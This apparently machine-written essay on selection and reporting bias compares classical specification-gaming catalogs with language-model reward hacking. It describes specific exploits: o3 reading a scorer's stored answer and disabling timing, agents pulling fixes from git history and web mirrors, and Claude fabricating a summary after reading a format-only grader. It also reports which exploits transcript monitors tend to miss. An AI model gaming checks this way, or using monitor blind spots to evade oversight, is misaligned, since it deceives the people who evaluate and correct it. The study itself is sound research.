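# Selection and reporting effects in comparing classical and language-model specification gaming

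## The two records and the patterns that seem to be missing

Specification gaming is behavior that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the objective's designer intended. Researchers who work on language models mostly call it reward hacking. It was familiar in machine learning well before language models. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reported a collection of around 60 examples, most of them from programs that played games, controlled simulated robots or evolved designs. We call these published examples the classical record. Language models have since produced a record of their own, in which several of the best-known classical patterns (classes of exploits that share a mechanism) seem rare or missing.

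Two methods produced most of the classical record. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a score computed by a reward function, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. In evolutionary search, the experimenter scores many candidate designs with a fitness function, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. The experimenter measures how far each controller walks before the robot falls, then breeds from those that went farthest. In both methods, the designer conveys the goal to the system only through the score.

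### The boat race

The model case of a classical entry comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI used CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems. Most players understand that the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough.

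The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The mechanism is simple. A target that reappears pays again, so the score keeps rising for as long as the boat keeps circling. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as one of bad reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Shaping can be made safe if it is "potential-based". The designer assigns each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* earns γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount on later reward. With γ = 1, the payments around any closed loop add up to zero, because the agent ends at the potential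 it started from. A flat payment per target has no such cancellation. (In OpenAI's own account, though, the payments are just the game's score, and nobody added them to help the agent learn. Even the most famous example has shifted a little in the retelling.)

### A language-model case

Developers now train language models on many tasks that a program can check. In the procedure that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model receives a question *Q* and writes several answers *a*₁, …, *a*_G. A verifier *V* returns a reward *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the answer passes its check and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. This works especially well for mathematics and coding, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead takes its reward from people's preferences, usually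 through a second model that learns to predict them. A checker is less noisy than human preference, but it captures only a narrow notion of quality, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a small office-style exercise around that weakness. They gave models a command line and a set of tasks, each described in its own text file, and left one file empty. They told the models in the prompt that the scoring code would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one transcript, the log of a model's run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarize was missing. It read the scoring script, found that it checked only format, and made up a summary instead of leaving the item out or reporting the problem.

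The boat and the invented summary are both examples of specification gaming. The boat's agent learned to circle through training on the score, while Claude read its instructions and the grader and took the shortcut within a single run.

### Four classical patterns

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents early and recent cases side by side. The early ones include the boat and a simulated body that exploits a simulator bug to move along the ground. In most of the recent ones, models hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work, tamper with the tests, or search for the answers. In a June 2026 audit that Rogero cites, the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved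 a known fix instead of deriving one.

Four older patterns stand out. One is the reward loop, as in the boat example, where the agent repeatedly collects an intermediate reward and never completes the task.

Another pattern is avoiding a loss by ending the episode or declining to play it. The familiar example is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely just before it would have lost. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. When the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They did no computation, so they never reached the limit.

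Simulator and numerical bugs account for much of the classical record. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. A force too large for the computer to store overflowed to zero, which was scored as perfect because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot. Cheney's evolved soft robots depended on a different flaw. Their simulator took coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so evolution favored bodies with only a few cells. The bottom cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's corrective push made the creature vibrate across the floor.

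The last of the four is fooling an observer through the camera's view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. A robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

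These four make the records look more separate than they are. GenProg also "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct outputs, and every program in the population then received a perfect score. Either exploit could appear in a 2026 list of coding-agent exploits. The newer record therefore continues part of the older one, but it is unclear why these particular patterns dropped out.

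### Real absence or artifact

Perhaps language models don't do these things, or do them much less often. There are decent reasons to expect this. In 2016 OpenAI suggested that an agent with experience of many similar games might infer a "common sense" preference for finishing the race. A language model gets something similar from its training text, and it usually has the task described in words as well. Rogero describes a progression from simple exploits, which early systems found more or less by accident, to deliberate cheating. If that is right, the old patterns could be the accidental exploits of weaker systems.

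The other possibility is that the absence is an artifact. Perhaps language models would do the same things if they had the chance. Or perhaps they already do, but the cases never reach a public list because nobody looked, the behavior was not visible in the logs, or the people who saw it did not publish.

The boundary between these explanations is not sharp. A verifier that scores only the finished answer, as 1 or 0, gives no intermediate reward that a model could collect in a loop. If models trained that way never loop, the absence of loops is real, but it results from the tasks rather than from any tendency of the models to avoid loops. How they would behave in a setting with a repeating reward remains open, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, placed in a text version of a small boat-race world, stepped back and forth between two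 squares to collect reward.

### From event to catalog entry

It helps to follow an exploit from the moment it happens to its entry in a catalog, meaning a public list of examples from many sources. There are six links in the chain:

1. Opportunity: the system is in a setting where the exploit is available and would pay.
2. Occurrence: the system takes it.
3. Visible trace: the run leaves something a person could recognize, such as a strange score, a video or a transcript.
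4. Notice: somebody does recognize it.
5. Disclosure: the people who know about it, or their employer, make it public.
6. Listing: whoever maintains a catalog finds the case and adds it.

The boat-racing example passed every step needed for a case to enter the record. The targets reappeared after being hit, and training found a lagoon where the boat could keep hitting them. The behavior was easy to see on screen, although the score alone would have looked like success. OpenAI published the case with no apparent embarrassment, and it was a natural fit for *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which merged several lists into one.

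Many cases are lost before they reach the record. Lehman and colleagues report that most surprises in digital evolution spread only by word of mouth, so the classical record lost many at disclosure. Language-model training has a different problem at the fourth link. Rogero notes that models write so much reasoning that developers often have other models screen it. What those monitors flag depends partly on what their designers thought to look for.

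The losses multiply. If *N* is the number of opportunities, and each *p* is the share of cases that survive a link after surviving the earlier ones, the expected number of catalog entries is

*N* × *p*(occurrence) × *p*(trace) × *p*(notice) × *p*(disclosure) × *p*(listing).

As an invented example, suppose two kinds of system each commit the same exploit 100 times. Half of the cases leave a trace, and people notice two fifths of those, which leaves 20 known cases for each system. One community publishes half of its known cases and the other publishes a twentieth. Catalogs then include half of the published cases. The first system ends up with five entries on average and the second with half an entry, which more often than not means none. A reader who sees a pattern in one record and nothing in the other might reasonably conclude that the second system doesn't behave that way, even though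 both systems behaved identically. A difference at any of the other stages would have the same effect.

General secrecy would not be enough to explain the absence of a pattern that was common to begin with. A company that publishes little will have a short record, but if it withholds all patterns equally, the mix should stay roughly the same. If loops are missing while test tampering remains plentiful, either some step between the behavior and the published record filters out loops more than tampering, or loops were so uncommon that ordinary losses removed them all. A monitor that looks for edited tests but misses pointless repetition would lose loops in the first way.

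### Training runs and evaluation runs

The records differ in whether the model was learning from its reward when the behavior was observed, and this affects nearly every link. The boat circled during training, and the reward for circling taught it to circle. In an ordinary evaluation, researchers receive the score and the model does not change. Claude's invented summary earned no reward that could have shaped the model. The run shows that Claude was already disposed to act that way, but not where the disposition came from.

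Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues keep training-time and deployment-time gaming separate for this reason, then look for a link between them. They compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks (301%) than on others (43%). These results are consistent with models learning to exploit graders in training and continuing to do so afterward, but they also have other possible explanations. The later models may have generalized from harmless reasoning, and some of the earlier ones were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

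*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a more direct test by training models on a task with a known loophole and then measuring their behavior on a different task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval, a separate coding test, rose from 0.03 to 0.38 after fine-tuning on synthetic data and then reinforcement learning on the loophole task. So reward hacking can transfer between tasks. But the hacking mechanisms differed between the two settings, which matters a good deal when comparing patterns, because the exploit seen in an evaluation may not be the one the model practiced in training.

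Cheating in an evaluation also doesn't prove that training rewarded cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from what it calls task gaming, where a model cheats on a task described to it in words, and notes that either can occur without the other. For instance, training on documents about reward hacking can induce task gaming, and some people suspect that sound rewards for persistence can generalize into it.

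The classical record consists largely of exploits that a reward or fitness function selected. Recent language-model cases have mostly come from tests of finished models; Çağatan and Zhao note that investigators typically found them after the fact, in proprietary systems that outsiders cannot retrain. Comparing the two records therefore largely means comparing training with evaluation, which is a problem especially for reward loops. The boat's loop grew because every lap earned reward and training strengthened whatever had earned reward. An ordinary evaluation doesn't reinforce behavior, so a model could have looped during much of its training without the loops appearing in any catalog built from evaluations.

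---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out the METR kernel example because, according to the research note, the tool refused the metr.org copy of the post as "not to be used", and the Substack page carries the same post. I used the data-entry case from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead. If you clear the post, the kernel example can go under "A language-model case". Until then, later sections should not refer back to it.

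## How the classical lists were put together

Much of the classical record reaches readers through two compilations from 2018, an article on digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues and a spreadsheet started by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Both depend on volunteers, so an exploit was listed only if someone remembered it, thought it worth passing on and knew that a collector wanted it. The mix of patterns on these lists therefore reflects who contributed as well as how the systems behaved.

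### The call for anecdotes

The organizers of the article sent a call for anecdotes to digital-evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The 2020 journal version gives the same two numbers as the 2018 preprint. (Anyone who counts the headings will get 27, because several of them cover more than one story.)

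Only 11 of the collection's 27 headings are about gaming. Some of these are under misspecified fitness functions, where the score failed to capture what the experimenter wanted. The others are under unintended debugging, where evolution exploited a fault in a simulator or in hardware. The remaining 16 headings cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, such as a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when it had to keep its feet off the ground, and results that resemble biology, such as digital parasites. The call was for surprises, so an experimenter who half expected an exploit and patched it had no surprise to submit.

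Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why so few of these results had appeared in print. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective for a paper. The surprising result usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way. By convention, a paper reports the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. So researchers fixed the bug, refocused the experiment and told the story at conferences. The organizers suspect that many stories have already been lost as people retired.

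Two of their cases show how easily results can go unreported. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model, evolution exploited another flaw in it, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Researchers in that position have little reason to write up the exploits. The second case, which did not involve gaming, could have gone unreported because the researcher didn't at first see that his result mattered. Frénoy, then a master's student, found that some digital organisms had kept a costly gene because it overlapped with a vital one. He thought this was an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

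The article concludes that surprise in digital evolution is common rather than exceptional. The ninety submissions show that there were many such stories, but not how often surprises occur, because nobody knows how many experiments the respondents had run or how many people read the call and had nothing to send. The organizers suggest a survey of practitioners as a next step.

### Krakovna's spreadsheet

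Krakovna began with other people's lists, including the Lehman collection, and put their examples into a common format. She also set up a form where anyone could submit a case. She admitted that specification gaming was a somewhat vague category, but she wanted behavior that was clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. She screened out results that were merely surprising. The list had 30 examples in April 2018, and another 20 had come in through the form by the time she looked back on it. She estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours, since others had done the hard work of finding and summarizing the cases.

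In Krakovna's view, the list caught on because it was fun, standardized, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. People posted their favorite examples on Twitter, and after one burst of attention she reported a number of new submissions. So the list grew partly because people were reading it, and someone who has just enjoyed the story of the circling boat is probably quicker to recognize another circling agent than a duller kind of failure.

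*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet in a public code repository, has 62 entries, the newest of which cites a 2021 paper. Fourteen come from the Lehman collection. Another ten credit the writer Gwern Branwen, whose essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* ends with a collection of examples. Five credit Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2020 post about the list with Krakovna, and four came from anonymous users of the form. Only one entry clearly concerns a language model, which learned to write obscenities after a coding error flipped the sign of its reward.

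The lists borrow from one another, so adding up their entries can count the same discovery more than once. In the Atari game Q\*bert, for example, an agent trained with an evolutionary algorithm found a bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million. The Lehman collection, Branwen's essay and the spreadsheet all include this case, but it is a single discovery by one team in Freiburg.

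### How people noticed

The spreadsheet has columns for authors, sources and videos, but none for how anyone found the exploit. A rough coding of 21 entries, every third one in spreadsheet order starting with the first, gives some idea. The coding takes each entry's source from the spreadsheet's credits. To classify how the exploit was noticed, it uses the first clue in the entry or in any fuller account in the Lehman collection or Branwen's essay. The clue can be a suspicious result, something found by inspecting the system's internals, or something seen by watching the system. If there is no clue, the coding uses whether the entry links to a video or picture, which is weak evidence that somebody saw the exploit happen.

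Of the 21, five come from the Lehman collection, three from Branwen, two from other people's lists, six from named individuals and one from an anonymous submission. The other four have no credit.

| First clue | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious result | Aircraft landing, model-based planner, tic-tac-toe memory bomb | 3 |
| Inspection of a network or circuit | Mushroom data order, logic gate, pinball | 3 |
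| Watching, explicitly reported | None | 0 |
| No clue, but a video or picture | Boat race, floor collisions, goal classifier, spinning half-cheetah, indolent cannibals, Q\*bert million, Pong reward model, robot hand | 8 |
| No clue and no video or picture | Eurisko fleet, suffocation, oscillator, sorting program, soccer robot, superweapons, wall sensor | 7 |

The result is only illustrative because the sample is small, another starting point would change the counts, and the original papers may describe discoveries that the lists leave out. Still, 15 of the 21 entries include no account of how people noticed the gaming, which is the most useful information for working out what they missed.

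The longer stories often begin with someone noticing an odd number and investigating it. Krcah was evolving creatures to jump when some of them scored almost ten times better than before. He watched them and saw a body on a long pole that kicked its foot up and fell over headfirst. In the program-repair experiment where one program deleted the answer files, perfect scores suddenly appeared, and only manual inspection showed that the programs were still broken. Ofria had set up a filter to remove digital organisms that replicated faster than their parents, yet replication rates started to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the inputs of his test environment and stop replicating there.

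In the pinball case, researchers first made heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced a game-playing network and found that the flippers no longer had much influence. They then looked at those games and saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

An exploit that raises a score by five percent and looks fairly normal would not stand out in either its score or its behavior. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look regularly at what their simulated solutions do, which suggests that some were not doing this.

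### What survives retelling

To be listed, an exploit had to be seen by someone who understood it well enough to explain it, and it had to be worth repeating. Most descriptions in the spreadsheet are a sentence or two long, and 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture. Footage helps but isn't essential, since a description like "It deleted the answer files" is clear without it.

Comparing the two compilations gives a small test of what gets lost. The two gaming categories in the Lehman collection describe about 21 distinct exploits, of which the spreadsheet has 16. The missing five are:

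- creatures that scored well for height simply by being tall, static towers;
- repaired programs that slept forever to stay under a processor limit;
- an optical design with a lens more than 20 meters thick;
- chaotic piles of underground rock that matched seismic echoes;
- a robot arm with a dead main motor that swung itself around by whipping its elbow.

The spreadsheet includes Krcah's pole-vaulter and the deleted files but omits his tower and the sleeping programs. We would expect this if people prefer to retell stories in which something happens. But five cases are very few, and the giant lens, which is also missing, is as good a story as most of the entries. Krakovna's criterion may also explain some of the omissions. The arm, for example, did reach its target, so its behavior is hard to call a clear hack.

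A better example comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, which Branwen quotes. They trained a simulated arm to stack bricks, with rewards for intermediate steps, and describe three failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick without stacking it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. In the third, it flipped the brick over, because the reward used the wrong point on the brick to measure its height. Only the flip is in the spreadsheet. Yet the arm that held on to its brick failed much as the boat did, by collecting an intermediate reward and never finishing the task. So the classical lists probably undercount even their most famous pattern when the example is boring.

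This effect can be large enough to reverse which behavior looks more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robot arms flip the brick in 10 projects and sit holding it in 100. If each flip has a one-in-five chance of reaching a list and each case of holding has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the list would on average have two flips for every case of holding, although holding was ten times as common.

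Failed exploits are even rarer on the lists, partly because evolutionary search and reinforcement learning both eliminate tricks that don't increase fitness or reward. Researchers tend to look at the end of a run, when the tricks that remain are mostly ones that worked.

The four patterns that seem to be missing from language models all make entertaining examples. A boat going in circles, a creature shaken along the ground by a simulator bug and a robot hand in front of a camera make good videos, and a program that pauses Tetris forever is entertaining even when described in one sentence. Tampering with tests is dull to watch, and the spreadsheet has very little of it. Some of the contrast between the classical and language-model records could therefore come from the classical one, which overrepresents entertaining examples.

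I would not push this too far, since retelling can't explain everything.

The spreadsheet includes reward loops from several unrelated groups over two decades. In 1998, a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for progress toward a goal but not penalized for moving away learned to ride in circles around it. In 1999, a soccer robot vibrated against the ball to collect a reward for touching it. In 2019, an agent playing Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the same enemy. Loops may make up an inflated share of the list because they are vivid, but these cases show that they did occur repeatedly.

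### Stories nobody can check

Retelling can also create cases. In a well-known cautionary tale, the army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work, but it has learned to detect the weather, because the tanks were photographed in one kind of weather and the empty landscapes in another.

Branwen collected printed versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found that they disagree about nearly every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the photographs of them are sunny or cloudy. In some versions the researchers discover the mistake within hours, and in others they discover it during a demonstration for officers. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network. None of the versions leads back to an original report.

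The tank legend most likely began with a question from Edward Fredkin, who worked on computer vision in the early 1960s. He recalled attending a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen connects the talk with work by Kanal and Randall, whose 1964 paper mentions no such failure. Kanal later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If this reconstruction is right, secrecy helped the legend persist, because the people who could have corrected it could not publish their results.

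The story still appears in a public catalog, the AI Incident Database, where Branwen's debunking is *Report 422* under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". Krakovna's spreadsheet doesn't include the tanks, which in any case would be an example of bad training data rather than a gamed objective. Branwen gathered real examples of faulty rewards as a better alternative to the legend, and some of them went into the spreadsheet.

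Real experiments can also be misreported. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would spot the problem when given a tool that explains a classifier's decisions. Branwen points out that a 2017 article described the flaw as an accident.

The spreadsheet was compiled more carefully than that, though not consistently. One entry, about a Roomba with no rear bumper sensors that learned to drive backward, is based on a tweet. Another, about an image classifier that inferred labels from the files' locations on a hard drive, is based on a Hacker News comment. In a third, computer-controlled enemies in the game Elite Dangerous acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently because of a networking fault, and it isn't clear that they were gaming any objective.

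Stricter checking can exclude real cases. Alex Irpan, who works on reinforcement learning, passed on three stories from other researchers, noting that they were secondhand and that he had seen no videos. In one, an agent learning to navigate a room walked out of bounds because ending the episode at zero was better than risking a long series of penalties. The spreadsheet credits Irpan for two entries, both backed by published papers, but includes none of these three stories. That standard is sensible for a catalog, but it leaves out a clear example of quitting to avoid a loss that quite possibly happened.

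Doubtful entries are probably a smaller problem for the comparison than missing ones. Removing the Roomba, hard drive and superweapons entries would leave 59 others and all four patterns in question.

### Whether a list has to be a sample

These criticisms may fault the compilers for something they never attempted. Lehman and colleagues call their examples of misspecified fitness far from exhaustive, and Krakovna used her list partly for outreach. She found that people who hear one example tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. Fifty examples make that reply much less convincing. Selection hardly matters for this purpose, because one well-documented case, such as the boat, is enough to prove that an agent can behave that way, and fifty different hacks prove that there are many ways to go wrong.

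The objection is right about that use of the lists, but the compilers went somewhat further. Krakovna introduced hers as intended to be comprehensive, and the Lehman article uses an abundance of stories to support a claim about how common surprise is. More importantly, anyone who says that a pattern is missing from language models is treating the lists as a sample, whatever the compilers intended. That inference is sound only if each pattern had a roughly similar chance of being listed in both eras, which a mailing-list call or an open form does not ensure.

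Looking back on her list of specification gaming examples, Krakovna noted that it had no real example of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward, as opposed to exploiting a bug. The program that deleted its answer files comes close. She suggested that the agents of the time probably had too few actions available, rather than concluding that they were disinclined to take such control. A program that can only move a joystick can't rewrite its scoring code. Coding agents can often edit the tests used to judge their work, and tampering with tests is now among the most familiar examples in the language-model record.

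## How exploits by language models are noticed

A short clip was often enough to show researchers the problem in a classical exploit, whatever first made them look at it. Anyone who watches the CoastRunners boat for half a minute can tell that it isn't racing.

A coding agent that edits its own tests leaves a long transcript. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, the average run during reinforcement learning takes roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about the length of a novel. Each training step produces some 25,000 of these runs, too many for anyone to read. Developers and evaluators filter transcripts before reading them, so they mostly find exploits with the features their filters select.

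| Way of looking | What goes in | What it flags | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scores | The scores of many runs | Scores too high to believe | Failed attempts, and cheating that barely changes the score |
| Monitors | Transcripts, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Runs that fit the monitor's instructions or examples | Unfamiliar exploits and omissions |
| Human reading | A small selection of transcripts | Whatever the reader recognizes | Runs that nobody selected, and tricks that take expertise to spot |
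| Word searches | The text of transcripts | Words chosen in advance | Exploits that the model describes differently or not at all |
| User complaints | Sessions in real use | Results that bother somebody | Results that users don't check or don't mind |
| Search agents | The task environment | Exploits that work | Whether other models use them |

### Abnormal scores

The easiest check is to sort runs by score and read the highest-scoring ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this with OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR's June 2025 post, describes a result that looked too good. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, then compared its output with an answer that the scoring code had already computed. o3 wrote code that traced back through the running program, found that answer and returned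 it. The code also switched off the synchronization that the scorer needed to measure running time. As a result, the output was correct and seemed to take almost no time.

METR found cheating among the top-scoring runs in three families of RE-Bench tasks, then read every o3 run in those families. It found far more cases this way, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced top scores. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run that METR generated.

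Scores can also expose an exploit during training. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, came in one Monday to find that a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, had leapt 20% over the weekend. At about 64%, it would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, trace the leap to the projects' git history, the log of every change to the code. The copies given to the agent still contained later changes, including the fix it was supposed to write. (Somebody had reported this flaw in the benchmark the year before.)

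Poolside removed the later history, reviewed more runs and found more exploits. Agents tried to download the project from GitHub to look for the fix. When GitHub was blocked, they tried package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site. Not all of these attempts worked. The team had noticed the first exploit from the score, but needed to read the runs to find the rest.

The jump in Poolside's score was easy to notice because it was large, sudden and confined to one benchmark. If the same exploit had spread gradually over two months of training, Poolside could have mistaken the rising score for real progress.

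Cheating can also leave a score close to what honest work would have produced. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In the Cursor audit, the auditing model attributed 63% of these successes to a known fix, which is about 55% of all the tasks. When Cursor removed the git history and blocked nearly all internet access, the score fell only 14 points, to 73.0%. So Opus could probably have solved most of the tasks on which it cheated, and cheating on those tasks did not noticeably raise its score.

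Rerunning a benchmark with the loophole closed is a useful check, but only if somebody already knows about the loophole. In one such rerun, the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

A search for outliers usually covers only the highest scores. It should be good at finding numerical bugs like the overflow that gave Feldt's aircraft controllers nearly perfect scores. It is little help in finding an agent that quits to avoid a loss, because quitting often produces an ordinary low score.

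Cheating does not always produce an abnormal score. In HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks, many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and no score can exceed 1. A run that cheats successfully gets the same 1 as a run that solves the problem, so METR needed another method to detect cheating there.

### Monitors that read transcripts

For HCAST, METR gave o3's transcripts to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The instructions asked it to point out cheating or "hacky" ways of getting a high score, and to estimate how likely it was that the cheating was intentional. METR then reviewed the flagged runs by hand, because the monitor raised many false alarms, as the search for high scores had. It confirmed reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs and warned that it might have missed some. (The figure is for an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released.)

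The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times higher, at about 30% of runs. METR suggests the rate may have been higher because o3 could see the entire scoring function on those tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the attempts. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

The comparison also mixes two detection methods. On RE-Bench, METR read every run in the task families where cheating had turned up, while on HCAST it read only the runs that a crude monitor had flagged. This difference could explain part of the gap in cheating rates, but hardly all of it. If o3 had cheated equally often on both, the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the cheating on HCAST.

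METR's cross-check suggests that the monitor was better than that. METR applied both methods to a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), this time without reading the rest of each family. The monitor found four of the five known cases and the scores revealed three, with two found by both methods. These counts exclude any cases that both methods missed, though the overlap gives some basis for estimating how many there were.

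Five cases are too few to measure a monitor's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it finds. In October 2025 METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, for testing monitors against human-labeled runs. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen case of cheating a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of real cases.

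Exploits are rare in most collections of runs, so even an accurate monitor can flag more clean runs than real cases. Suppose a monitor with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate checks 10,000 transcripts, and 0.7% of them contain cheating, the rate METR found on HCAST. The monitor flags about 60 of the 70 real cases and about 500 of the 9,930 clean runs. Someone then has to read about 560 transcripts to confirm 60 cases, and the other ten are missed. An evaluator who doesn't have time to read that many will raise the threshold and miss more cases.

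Monitors also do worse on the transcripts that most resemble real work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.962. But on MALT and TRACE, which contain long runs with many tool calls, four of the strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their sensitivity was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that these two datasets differ from the others in several ways, including length and the mix of exploits, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

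Even in these tests, Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. The average run in Xiaomi's training was more than three times that length, so the same sensitivity may well not hold there.

Performance also varies by type of exploit. The same four monitors correctly classified 98% to 100% of examples labeled as reward tampering, where a model rewrites the code that computes its reward, but only 54% to 72% of examples of environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a check passes. The second range is rough because there were at most 43 examples. If the pattern holds, monitors are most reliable on exploits similar to the test tampering that already makes up much of the language-model record.

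METR found with MALT that seeing a model's private reasoning makes little difference to finding reward hacking. It suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the output, for instance as code. In an earlier pilot, OpenAI ran a METR classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, including the private reasoning, and shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random others with METR. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking, and found it very similar to what o3 had written openly.

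A model's reasoning is much more useful for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, because sandbagging often leaves no sign in the output. An agent that quit to avoid a penalty would be similarly hard to detect, because it could look exactly like an agent that was stuck.

### Human reading

In most of these procedures, people confirm the flags and supply the labels for testing monitors, so their own misses are the hardest to measure.

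Most of what reviewers miss is probably in transcripts they never open. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without checking them by hand. Based on the runs it did check, METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would mean nearly 500 runs contain behavior that should have been labeled. By comparison, METR's searches had found fewer than 200 natural examples of all the behaviors it labeled. The other positive examples in MALT come from models that METR had instructed to misbehave. METR also warns against treating the share of positive labels as a base rate, since it depends on which tasks produce odd scores and which runs someone chose to read.

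A reader can open the right transcript and still miss the exploit in it. METR found cheating easy to spot when the model described its strategy, which o3 often did. Otherwise, the reader might need to know the task well and go through the code carefully. For example, a very fast program could be cleverly optimized or fake, and it may take a specialist to tell which.

Some cases remain debatable even after a careful reading. In one METR task, the agent often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it was not clearly cheating. In a similar case at Poolside, an agent working on a graphics task searched the web and found a related program on its author's website. The agent took inspiration from the program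 without copying it, which human programmers often do.

Better tools help reviewers notice exploits. Adams and colleagues report that simple improvements to how reviewers view transcripts had an outsized effect on how many failures they discovered. They have also been adding logs of agents' network requests, which would show a download that a reviewer might overlook in a long transcript.

### Words, complaints and late discoveries

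METR also searched transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "fast path" when it assembled MALT. Such a search is quick and works well when models use these words to describe their own exploits. It would not find an agent that collected the same reward repeatedly and described each step as ordinary progress.

Word counts work better for exploits that consist of words. Rogero recounts that several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model for that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Counting these words would show the trend clearly, but someone would first have to think of counting them.

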